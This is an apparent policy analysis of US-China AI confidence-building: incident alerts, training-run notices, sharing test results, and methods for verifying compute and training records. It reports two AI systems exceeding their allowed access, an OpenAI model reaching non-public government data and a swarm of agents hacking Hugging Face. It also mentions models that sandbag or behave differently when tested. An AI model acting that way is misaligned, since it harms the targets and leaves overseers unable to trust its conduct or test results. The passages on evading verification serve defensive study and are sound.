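Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes the meeting as warm despite friction over chips. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that both sides might prefer to build trust by starting with something easier than AI, such as farm trade.

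The two governments gave different accounts of what the presidents had agreed about AI. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported only that Xi had called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and mentioned no military agreement.

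If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But its scope depends on what counts as a major military action, and neither side could easily check whether the other had left a human in charge.

Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. Neither his remarks afterwards nor Xinhua's report mentions a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing practice or a working incident channel. It is therefore unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place, unless the governments count the presidents' conversation as that exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

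### What the incident channel lacks

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on which incidents the governments must report, who staffs the channel, or what either side must do after an alert. The announcements do not provide for verification either. The governments may have settled some of these details privately, as navies and missile forces often do, but companies would still need to know what to report to the governments.

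Two recent incidents show why the threshold matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If one of these targets had been a Chinese ministry, OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion and tell the US government, an official would have had to judge it serious enough to report, and the message would have had to reach someone in Beijing with the authority to hold back a response. A delay at any of these points could have led Chinese officials to conclude that they were under attack.

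Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Sun Chenghao, who like Xiao wants agreed contact points, told Lim and Kok that the two countries could start without trusting each other, because they only need to accept that both are vulnerable.

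A government receiving an alert would still need some trust in the sender. Radar can confirm a missile test, but a government that had attacked on purpose and wanted to avoid retaliation would also say that its AI system had malfunctioned. However, an attacker gains little by revealing an intrusion that its victim has not yet noticed, so an early warning is good evidence of an accident, especially if it includes enough detail to stop the damage. A warning sent after the victim has complained is much weaker evidence. The drawback of early warnings is that they reveal to a rival which of its own systems it failed to protect and what the sender's models can do.

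### Cold War conditions, present and missing

Lonergan thinks the Cold War offers some guidance on the prospects for AI confidence-building measures, but that today's geopolitics and the technology create both new difficulties and new opportunities.

The two countries do share a fear, as the navies did in 1972. Lonergan points out that both worry about AI's influence on nuclear decisions, and she quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". But China also sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule, so Chinese officials might want to hear about a model that spreads political criticism, which American officials would not regard as an incident.

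The American and Soviet governments commanded the ships, troops and missiles they gave notice about, but private companies run nearly all frontier models and may learn of an incident long before any official does. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal had an important gap because it did not involve the private sector. He thought an alert system was easily achievable but doubted that the two countries would use it effectively.

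The Cold War measures also relied on contact between professional counterparts. Naval officers who understood collisions met other naval officers, and staff at one risk reduction center wrote to staff at another. Asia Society finds that neither the United States nor China has an agency with both the skill to test models and the authority to act on the results. The US expertise is largely in the civilian testing center, which cannot control whether a company releases a model. In China, several ministries share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier risks.

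The AI dialogue also differs from the naval meetings because it grew out of trade talks and Bessent has a central role. His department, the Treasury, is close to the president but has little experience with AI. The two navies kept their yearly meetings largely separate from other disputes, but an argument about tariffs or chips could easily interrupt the AI dialogue because it is part of the same negotiation. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. For now, the connection may also help, because trade has given Trump and Xi a reason to meet three times in 2026.

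By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the American nuclear arsenal, and neither side expected to pull far ahead again. In AI, the United States still leads and wants to stay ahead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A country that is behind has reason to suspect that a request for openness is meant to measure its weakness. The Soviet Union objected to inspections on similar grounds for three decades, then accepted them within about 18 months of a new leader taking office.

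## Giving notice of training runs and sharing test results

The Cold War notices gave dates and places but no weapon designs. Two proposals would apply the same principle to frontier AI. Governments would warn each other before large training runs and share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Both are harder than announcing a missile launch, because radar cannot detect a training run and attackers can learn from test results.

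### What a notice would contain

A short notice might give only the developer's name, the month training will start and the run's rough size. The rival would learn more from each further detail, but disclosing it would also put the developer at some disadvantage.

| Item in the notice | What the rival learns | What the developer gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and purpose | Whether a company or an army is training the model | Some of its commercial or military plans |
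| Start date and length | When a more capable model may exist | The best week for theft or sabotage |
| Total operations | How the run compares with earlier ones | Its budget |
| Number and type of chips | How much computing the developer can gather in one place | Its suppliers, and any chips it should not have |
| Location | Where to point a satellite | A target |
| Code and data | What kind of model to expect | Its algorithmic secrets |

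The entry on chips is especially awkward for China, because an accurate notice could amount to admitting that it uses smuggled ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by MIRI researchers in November 2025, estimates that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and one million Nvidia H100 chips into the country.

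Some items also reveal more together than separately. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, but the developer gets only 40 percent of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, so the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run takes about 3 × 10^26 operations. It passes 10^26, a common legal threshold, after about 29 days.

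If a notice gave the total computation, the chips and the dates, the rival could divide the total by what the chips could have done at full speed and find that they ran at 40 percent of it. That figure measures how well the developer's engineers keep a huge cluster busy. A government could protect it by giving the total only as a range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations, and the start only as a month. The vaguer date would also make it harder to plan an attack.

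The example also shows why the developer has to give notice before the run starts. If it had to report only when the run passed 10^26, nearly a third of the training would already be over.

### Existing duties to tell a government

A government can tell a rival about training runs and test results only if it knows about them itself. Three laws or orders have used training compute to decide which developers must report to officials.

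| Rule | Threshold | Who is told, and what |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Commerce Department: current and planned training, protection of the weights, and results of safety tests |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | 10^25 operations | The European Commission: a notice within two weeks of the developer reaching the threshold or learning that it will |
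| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services: serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally |

President Biden's 2023 order came closest to a system of notice because it covered planned training. It also required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, the full speed of the 100,000 chips in the example. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His voluntary review has no such requirement, so Washington could now promise Beijing notice only of runs that American companies chose to report.

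SB 53 does not require notice of training either. Large developers normally send their risk summaries every three months. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. California exempts these reports from its public records law.

The EU's lower threshold covers many more training runs. The run in the example would pass 10^25 in less than three days. The EU's rule is also the only one of the three under which companies routinely report to a foreign government. An American and a Chinese developer that both offer large models in Europe must give the Commission the same notice. But the Commission's job is not to reassure the United States and China about each other, and a developer that never offers its model in Europe does not have to report.

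### MIRI's proposed declarations and limits

The MIRI researchers sketch a path that begins with something like selective disclosure. Once a year, the United States and China would tell each other in confidence about their most consequential AI systems. They would describe each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of their data centers, but not weights or algorithms. The notices of major training runs and deployments would come at the same stage. The proposal offers this path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

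The full agreement is far more demanding. It bans training above 10^24 operations, about one three-hundredth of the run in the example, and requires no permission for runs below 10^22. A developer that wants to use an amount between those limits must first submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before training starts, so either country could stop the other's run. An international technical body can then monitor the training, ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

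Each country would also have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

The proposal sets a low limit on cluster size because large clusters can finish a training run very quickly. By its figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, while 100,000 could do it in under three hours. Nobody could respond to notice of a run that short, so the agreement relies on permission and constant monitoring.

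Under the agreement, developers would hand over all code and data. They would have few new training methods to lose by doing so, because the agreement also bans research into better methods and allows monitored runs to use only those on an approved list. Data is more sensitive, so the international staff could examine it only under supervision, and inspectors could not take any away. The proposal acknowledges that verification might still leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead.

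The same bargain would not work while both countries were still improving their methods, because a notice that included code would give the rival each new improvement. While the race continues, MIRI's earlier stage, with its confidential summaries, is the more realistic model.

The research ban also keeps the thresholds effective. At the rate the proposal uses, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors.

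### Capable models below the threshold

Algorithmic progress has already weakened the compute thresholds in current law. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan attributed the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders had often overestimated the company's compute and that many of the models had used far less than 10^26 operations, as 机器之心 reported. The totals include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

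A rule requiring notice at 10^26 would have missed every one of those models. They also fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although some were at the frontier when Anthropic released them. But Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, and a commenter below the LessWrong post guessed that its strongest, Mythos and Fable, had used more compute. If so, the rule would cover the best models but not those just behind them.

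Legislators could lower the threshold to keep covering equally capable models. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 10^26 in late 2023 would have to drop to about 4 × 10^24 by late 2026. But by MIRI's count, there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. A rival would receive many notices about mostly unremarkable models and might overlook an important one. The EU law handles this better than a fixed threshold because the Commission can change the number or designate a model below it as equally risky.

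The size of a training run also doesn't show the quality of its data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the best public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the best public datasets of each year. It found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better methods and model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs in the study used only 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the proportions may be different at the frontier. If they are similar, much of a developer's progress comes from better data, which a notice of chips and dates leaves out.

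Efficient training also makes it easier to cheat. According to MIRI's proposal, intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the example, 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days. A project small enough to have a chance of staying hidden could therefore match the computing used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models within a year, though it would also need Anthropic's methods and data. The covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario, with 500,000 chips, would reach 10^26 operations in less than six days.

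backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. The commenter who had guessed at the size of Mythos and Fable replied that it depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require, which may still be more than 10^26. Kaplan, too, still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A government that receives notice of a 10^27 run therefore still learns something important. It just can't conclude from a lack of notices that its rival is standing still.

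The disclosure also shows how much one published figure can change outsiders' estimates. Anthropic had announced that it would begin pretraining its next model in January 2027, but had not said how large the run would be. The same commenter had expected a frontier model of that year to take about 6 × 10^27 operations, and now guessed 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's. Part of the difference arises because the earlier figure counted less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster. Two governments would need to agree on how to count such operations before they could compare notices. MIRI's draft counts either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

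### Reporting loss or the use of chips

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested comparing models by pretraining loss instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers agree on loss limits that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Governments could also report a model's loss in a notice. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in data and methods as well as extra chips.

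Sharing test results can reveal a change of pace that a count of operations might miss. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

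The main weakness of loss is that it measures only the first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little on this measure, though they came out nearly three years apart. A rival that watched only the loss would have thought OpenAI was making almost no progress.

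Developers' figures are also hard to compare. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually report the average loss per token. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its loss look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Reporting loss per character would remove this difference if both developers used the same passage.

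A developer could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its measured loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still favor limits on loss, with a third party to judge compliance. That might work between American companies, but rival states would have to show auditors the code and data that reporting only the loss was supposed to keep secret.

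Another option is for companies to report how they use all their chips. Under the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies log every job their chips perform and regularly publish the share of computing used for each kind of work, and an independent auditor checks the figures. In one example, a company uses 66 percent of its computing to make models more capable. If it decides to slow down, it cuts that share to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers.

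For a worried rival, this may be the most useful figure. A developer cannot get around it by training more efficiently or by dividing a large run into small ones, and it shows whether the company has really changed direction. It reveals little about methods, but it requires agreement on which research counts as making models more capable. Dean and Larsen also admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if a company wants to evade it. With stronger auditing, they think they could limit the error to about 6 percent.

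Kaplan prefers to test what finished models can do. Anthropic's proposal would test a model's capabilities and measure both how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the developers' internal processes. Such testing would cover models that fall below a threshold, but the results arrive only after training, and sharing them with a rival creates other problems.

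### The test, the method, the score and the fix

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can break into a power company's network. It builds a copy of the network with several hidden flaws, gives the model hacking tools and lets it try 20 times. The model succeeds 7 times, and the developer then adds a filter to block hacking requests. The government could tell a rival about any part of this without revealing the rest.

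The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has published advice on what to share. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers only tests of whether models could help someone cause biological harm, but the same tiers make sense for tests of whether models could help with hacking.

| Part | What sharing it could give away | The Forum's advice for biological tests |
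|---|---|---|
| Test: the copied network and its flaws | Ways into real networks, and answers for a developer to train on | Publish the question under study and a harmless example. Keep private test sets private |
| Method: the tools, instructions and number of attempts | How to get more out of a model | Publish an outline. Share the details only with trusted experts |
| Score: 7 successes in 20 attempts | That the ability is within reach, and which model has it | Publish the main findings, unless they expose a weakness |
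| Fix: the filter | What the filter fails to catch | Keep a specific weakness private until the developer has repaired it or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed |

Scores are usually the easiest results to share. A rival told that a model scored 7 out of 20 learns how worried to be, but not how to attack anything. Sharing fixes can be even more valuable. When a test uncovers a flaw in software that both countries use, both are safer once they have repaired it. But a government that shares the repair too early may show its rival how to attack systems that still lack it.

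The Forum's middle tier, for trusted experts, is harder to apply between rivals. It includes government agencies, researchers and other developers, but the brief does not discuss hostile states. A reasonable approach is to ask whom a detail endangers. A full description of how terrorists might use AI to make a virus threatens both countries about equally, so their experts might discuss it in private. A method that makes a model better at hacking is riskier to share, because the rival's intelligence services could use it. Tests for biological dangers may therefore be easier to discuss than tests for hacking, even though the US government's review of frontier models measures only hacking.

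The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a result is of little use to an attacker, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. If the model does have the ability, the developer might publish only an overall level of risk.

This is sensible advice for a company, but a government that followed it would struggle to hide a bad result. If it sent ten pages whenever a model failed to hack the network and one line whenever it succeeded, the rival could tell the result from the length of the message. Once the rival was used to receiving good news, silence would be just as revealing. To prevent this, the two governments would have to agree in advance on which models to report on and on one form for all results, good and bad.

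### What rival scientists think they could share

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. Contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning knowledge that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. Their candidates include some verification methods, standards for managing risk, and risk evaluations.

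Their first specific example is the risk threshold, the test result at which a developer must act. A government that tells its rival "we will not release a model that succeeds more than 5 times in 20" reveals its intentions but not how anyone built the model. The threshold of the US government's hacking test is classified, but a rival could still learn what happens to a model that exceeds it.

Song and colleagues drew partly on a study by Bucknall and colleagues (2025), *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Bucknall and colleagues examined whether working together on a subject would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other, and concluded that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. A protocol might specify how many attempts testers should give a model,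 or how long they should spend trying to get around its safeguards. Each country could follow it at home with its own secret test questions.

Both documents show that scientists from rival countries can agree on what would be useful. But the Singapore contributors spoke only for themselves and did not discuss policy, and no government promised to share anything.

Allied governments have gone further. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports on them. An international network of government institutes, launched that November without China, has run joint testing exercises on models that all its members could use. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1. The American and British assessment of Kimi K3 was a later example of joint testing.

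Joint testing helps because testers can reach different results just by running their tests differently. Song and colleagues note that evaluations of a model's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment. If American testers give a model 20 attempts at a task and Chinese testers give it one, the two countries may report different levels of danger, and each may suspect the other of lying.

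### False and selective reports

Even if governments agree on a test method, one of them may want to mislead the others. It could test an older version of the model, leave the safety filters on, or give the model too few tools to show what it can do. It could also train the model to do badly on the tests. Some recent models recognize tests and behave differently in them, so even an honest government might report a misleading score without knowing it.

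A rival that cannot repeat a test has to consider how likely the sender would be to report the same score if the model were safe and if it were dangerous. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new American model is dangerous. An honest test would give a reassuring score to 90 percent of safe models and 10 percent of dangerous ones. If Beijing trusts the report, a reassuring score lowers its estimate to 10 percent. But if it believes Washington would find a way to report a reassuring score for 80 percent of dangerous models, the same score lowers its estimate only to 47 percent, even if the report is completely true.

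Washington could mislead a rival without lying, by choosing which test results to share. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of looking harmless on any one test, and the government runs 20 independent tests. There is an 88 percent chance that the model will look harmless on at least one of them, so a government that sees all the results before choosing which to send will usually have a reassuring one. The remedy is to name the tests before running them and then report every result, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

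Bad test results are usually easier to believe than good ones, because a government rarely gains by admitting that its own model is dangerous. But a government might exaggerate the danger of its AI to frighten a rival, as Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to frighten the United States.

Released models are the easiest case, because a rival can repeat the test and can examine an open-weight model without the developer watching. If the United States and China exchange testing practices, as Bessent expects, they could start with these models. Each could test the same open model by the same protocol and compare scores. If the scores matched, each would have some reason to think the other's testers were competent, though not yet that they would be honest about a secret model.

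A government could build some trust over time by sending its rival test scores for unreleased models. When a company later released one of these models, the rival could run the test itself and check whether the reported score was accurate. The comparison would be imperfect, because developers keep changing a model before release and add safeguards to the public version. It would also come months after the report, and it would be impossible for models that the company kept for its own research. To believe those scores, the rival would need its own people, or someone else it trusted, to run the test.

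## How much inspection security permits

A government that lets a rival's experts test a secret model also gives them a chance to learn how it was built. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many agreements to limit weapons. Often, any inspection thorough enough to expose cheating would reveal too much about the inspected country's weaknesses to be safe.

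### When rivals can agree to inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arming state could secretly build a new weapon, and a monitoring state offers it concessions not to. In each period the arming state can pay a cost k to attempt the weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state notices it with probability τ. Nobody can miss a finished weapon, so a cheat loses the concessions with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the arming state keeps its promise if

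[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the most the monitoring state can concede, and G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if it were punished.

Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 0.5, S is 5 and G is 20. The right side is 1.5, so the monitoring state must notice at least 22 percent of failed attempts. If the weapon is worth twice as much, with G at 40, it must notice at least 67 percent. Spies and satellites might be enough to reach 22 percent, but reaching 67 percent would probably require inspectors.

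Letting inspectors in raises τ, but the monitoring state also learns things that would help it in a war. If it learns too much, it gains more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The arming state can foresee this, so it refuses the inspections. If deterring cheating takes a detection rate of 67 percent and the arming state can safely allow only 50 percent, the two states cannot agree on any inspection.

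In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon, because they could make inspections more thorough. Much research on verifying AI agreements is therefore about how inspectors could check compliance without seeing a state's secrets.

### Palaces, battleships and missile plants

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. It was most protective of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid weapons programs and guarded him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him at the time. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

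Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Such exposure might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

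During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons they could count by satellite. Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to find, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials later realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive plants. The 1987 treaty banning these missiles relied on narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals objected to inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

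These cases fit the theory, but a government that does not want an agreement can also use fear of spying as an excuse. The missile treaty is the best evidence, because the same two countries failed to agree at first and succeeded after changing the inspection rules. But Gorbachev had also come to power in between. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that the uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to limit their weapons.

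### Covered equipment and hidden measurements

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but it can control what inspectors see, a practice called managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and open only a random selection of rooms. If it keeps something closed, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing banned is there. Inspectors can also run their chemical analyzers in a "blinded" mode, in which the software reports only compounds relevant to the treaty, not a company's other ingredients.

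Governments have rehearsed these inspections, but no member demanded a real one in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has little track record against a host determined to cheat.

Nuclear warheads pose a harder problem, because the radiation that proves a warhead is genuine also carries information about its design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices with an "information barrier". A detector measures the radiation, a sealed computer compares it with agreed limits, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the device does not store the measurement, and the inspector has to trust that it does not show green for everything.

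In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method of inspecting warheads that never records their secret design. The inspector first needs a reference warhead that is almost certainly genuine, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile. The host secretly preloads two identical sets of neutron detectors. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through at some spot, the host preloads the detector there with 700, so that the warhead brings it to 1,000. Every other detector should also end at 1,000, whatever the design.

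The inspector chooses at random which set to place behind the reference and which behind the warhead under test. A host with a fake warhead could load one set to disguise it, but the disguise would fail if the inspector put that set behind the reference. Each trial gives the host at most an even chance of escaping detection, and five trials reduce that to about 3 percent. Researchers later demonstrated the idea on simple metal blocks. No treaty has yet used such devices to confirm a warhead.

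### What AI inspectors would have to check

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, AI should be hard to inspect. The same chips can serve customers or train models, operators can switch between the two quickly, and a data center holds the weights and methods its owner most wants to protect.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that an inspector must check:

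- The developer really did the computing it declared.
- That computing followed the agreed rules.
- Known data centers did no other large-scale computing.
- There are no hidden data centers.

Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest check, so strong evidence for three of these claims does not make up for weak evidence for the fourth. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, because looking for smaller violations would mean intruding on many more people.

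Several proposed inspection methods need a "trusted cluster", a small computing site that both countries help secure. The inspecting country supplies and protects the chips, so it can trust the results. The host country controls the building, watches everyone who leaves, and makes sure only a short answer, such as pass or fail, gets out.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Readiness in late 2026 |
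|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples of a training record | Whether recorded steps lead to the recorded results | Weights, data and code, if a trusted cluster does the checking | Software tested on small models |
| Compute accounting | How much chip time the declared work leaves unexplained | The content of the work | Sensors tested on single chips |
| Chip security features | Which code and model produced a result | The code and model themselves | On the market, but probably not secure against a state |
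| Data center monitoring | The number of chips, their connections and fingerprints of their traffic | The content of the traffic | Cameras and chip counts now, traffic devices only as designs |
| Inspectors and interviews | What equipment is present and whether staff accounts agree | Anything outside the agreed rooms and questions | Available now |
| Whistleblowers | Whether insiders know of a violation | Technical details, if reports stay narrow | Governments could start soon, with uncertain results |

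### Re-running samples of a training record

During a long training run, a developer regularly saves the model's weights. Each pair of successive saves marks the beginning and end of a segment. An inspector could check the record in four steps:

1. The developer gives the inspector a short digital fingerprint of each save and of the data and code used between saves. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but the developer cannot change them later without changing the fingerprint.
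2. The inspector chooses some segments at random.
3. The developer loads those segments into a trusted cluster, which repeats the training.
4. The cluster reports whether the results match closely enough.

Suppose 2 percent of the recorded segments are false. Each random check has a 98 percent chance of missing them, so the chance that 100 checks all miss is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. The inspector therefore has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one false segment, and 149 checks raise that to 95 percent. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the record, so the method remains practical for very large runs.

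Smaller lies are much harder to find. If only 0.1 percent of segments are false, 100 checks have a less than 10 percent chance of finding one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that detecting this much misreporting with 96 percent confidence takes 3,200 checks.

The example assumes that the developer cannot predict which segments the inspector will choose, and that re-running a segment always shows whether it is true. If re-running exposes only half of false segments, 100 checks find a false segment 63 percent of the time instead of 87. Re-running can also wrongly reject true segments, because chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same work. If it rejects 1 percent of true segments, an honest developer has a 63 percent chance of failing at least one of 100 checks.

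Above all, the example assumes that the developer recorded all of its computing. If it secretly trained another model on 10,000 unrecorded chips, every recorded segment could still be accurate, and even re-running the whole record would not reveal the other model.

A developer could also invent a training record that passes inspection. It might join segments from different training runs, so that only a few transitions are false, or write "training" code that copies in weights prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest testing every segment in ways that take little computation, such as checking whether the model has memorized the data it was just trained on, as models normally do. They acknowledge that these defenses have had little testing and that someone may find a new way around them.

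Working software now exists for part of this process. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that signs a record of every training update and occasionally replays an update. On a model with 2 billion parameters, one five-hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model, it made training take up to 19 percent longer and use up to 11 percent more memory. Liu and Sharma designed the system to make scientific claims easier to check, and it relies on the developer being unable to forge the behavior of a disguised program running on the developer's own machines, which is risky when the developer has a government's help.

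Another design, *OVIG* (2026), is for customers who pay someone else to train a model. Its audits also replay random parts of the training, but the customer first publishes the starting model, data and training rules, which rival states would need to keep secret.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors use compute accounting to look for work that a developer did not declare. They count the chips in a data center and use power meters to measure how long the chips are active. They then calculate how much of that time the declared and verified work should have taken.

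The 100,000-chip training run in the previous section lasted 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. Its 3.1 × 10^26 operations would have taken all of that time if the chips worked at 40 percent of their top speed. If the developer's engineers reached 50 percent, the run would have needed only 173 million chip-hours. The other 43 million could have gone to a secret run of nearly 8 × 10^25 operations.

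An inspector could assume 50 percent from the start, but then an honest developer that manages only 40 percent would seem to be hiding a fifth of its computing. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable speed more carefully and helping developers reach it. Even so, they expect the method to leave a sizable margin of error.

Sensors might narrow that margin by showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, customer use and non-AI work, with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways that slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small updates into ordinary use. The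 software detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time after they added a rule for spotting the updates.

In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested software that was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

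This is a big improvement for a single chip, but even rare false alarms add up in a large data center. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, but it would have to be thousands of times lower for people to investigate every alarm.

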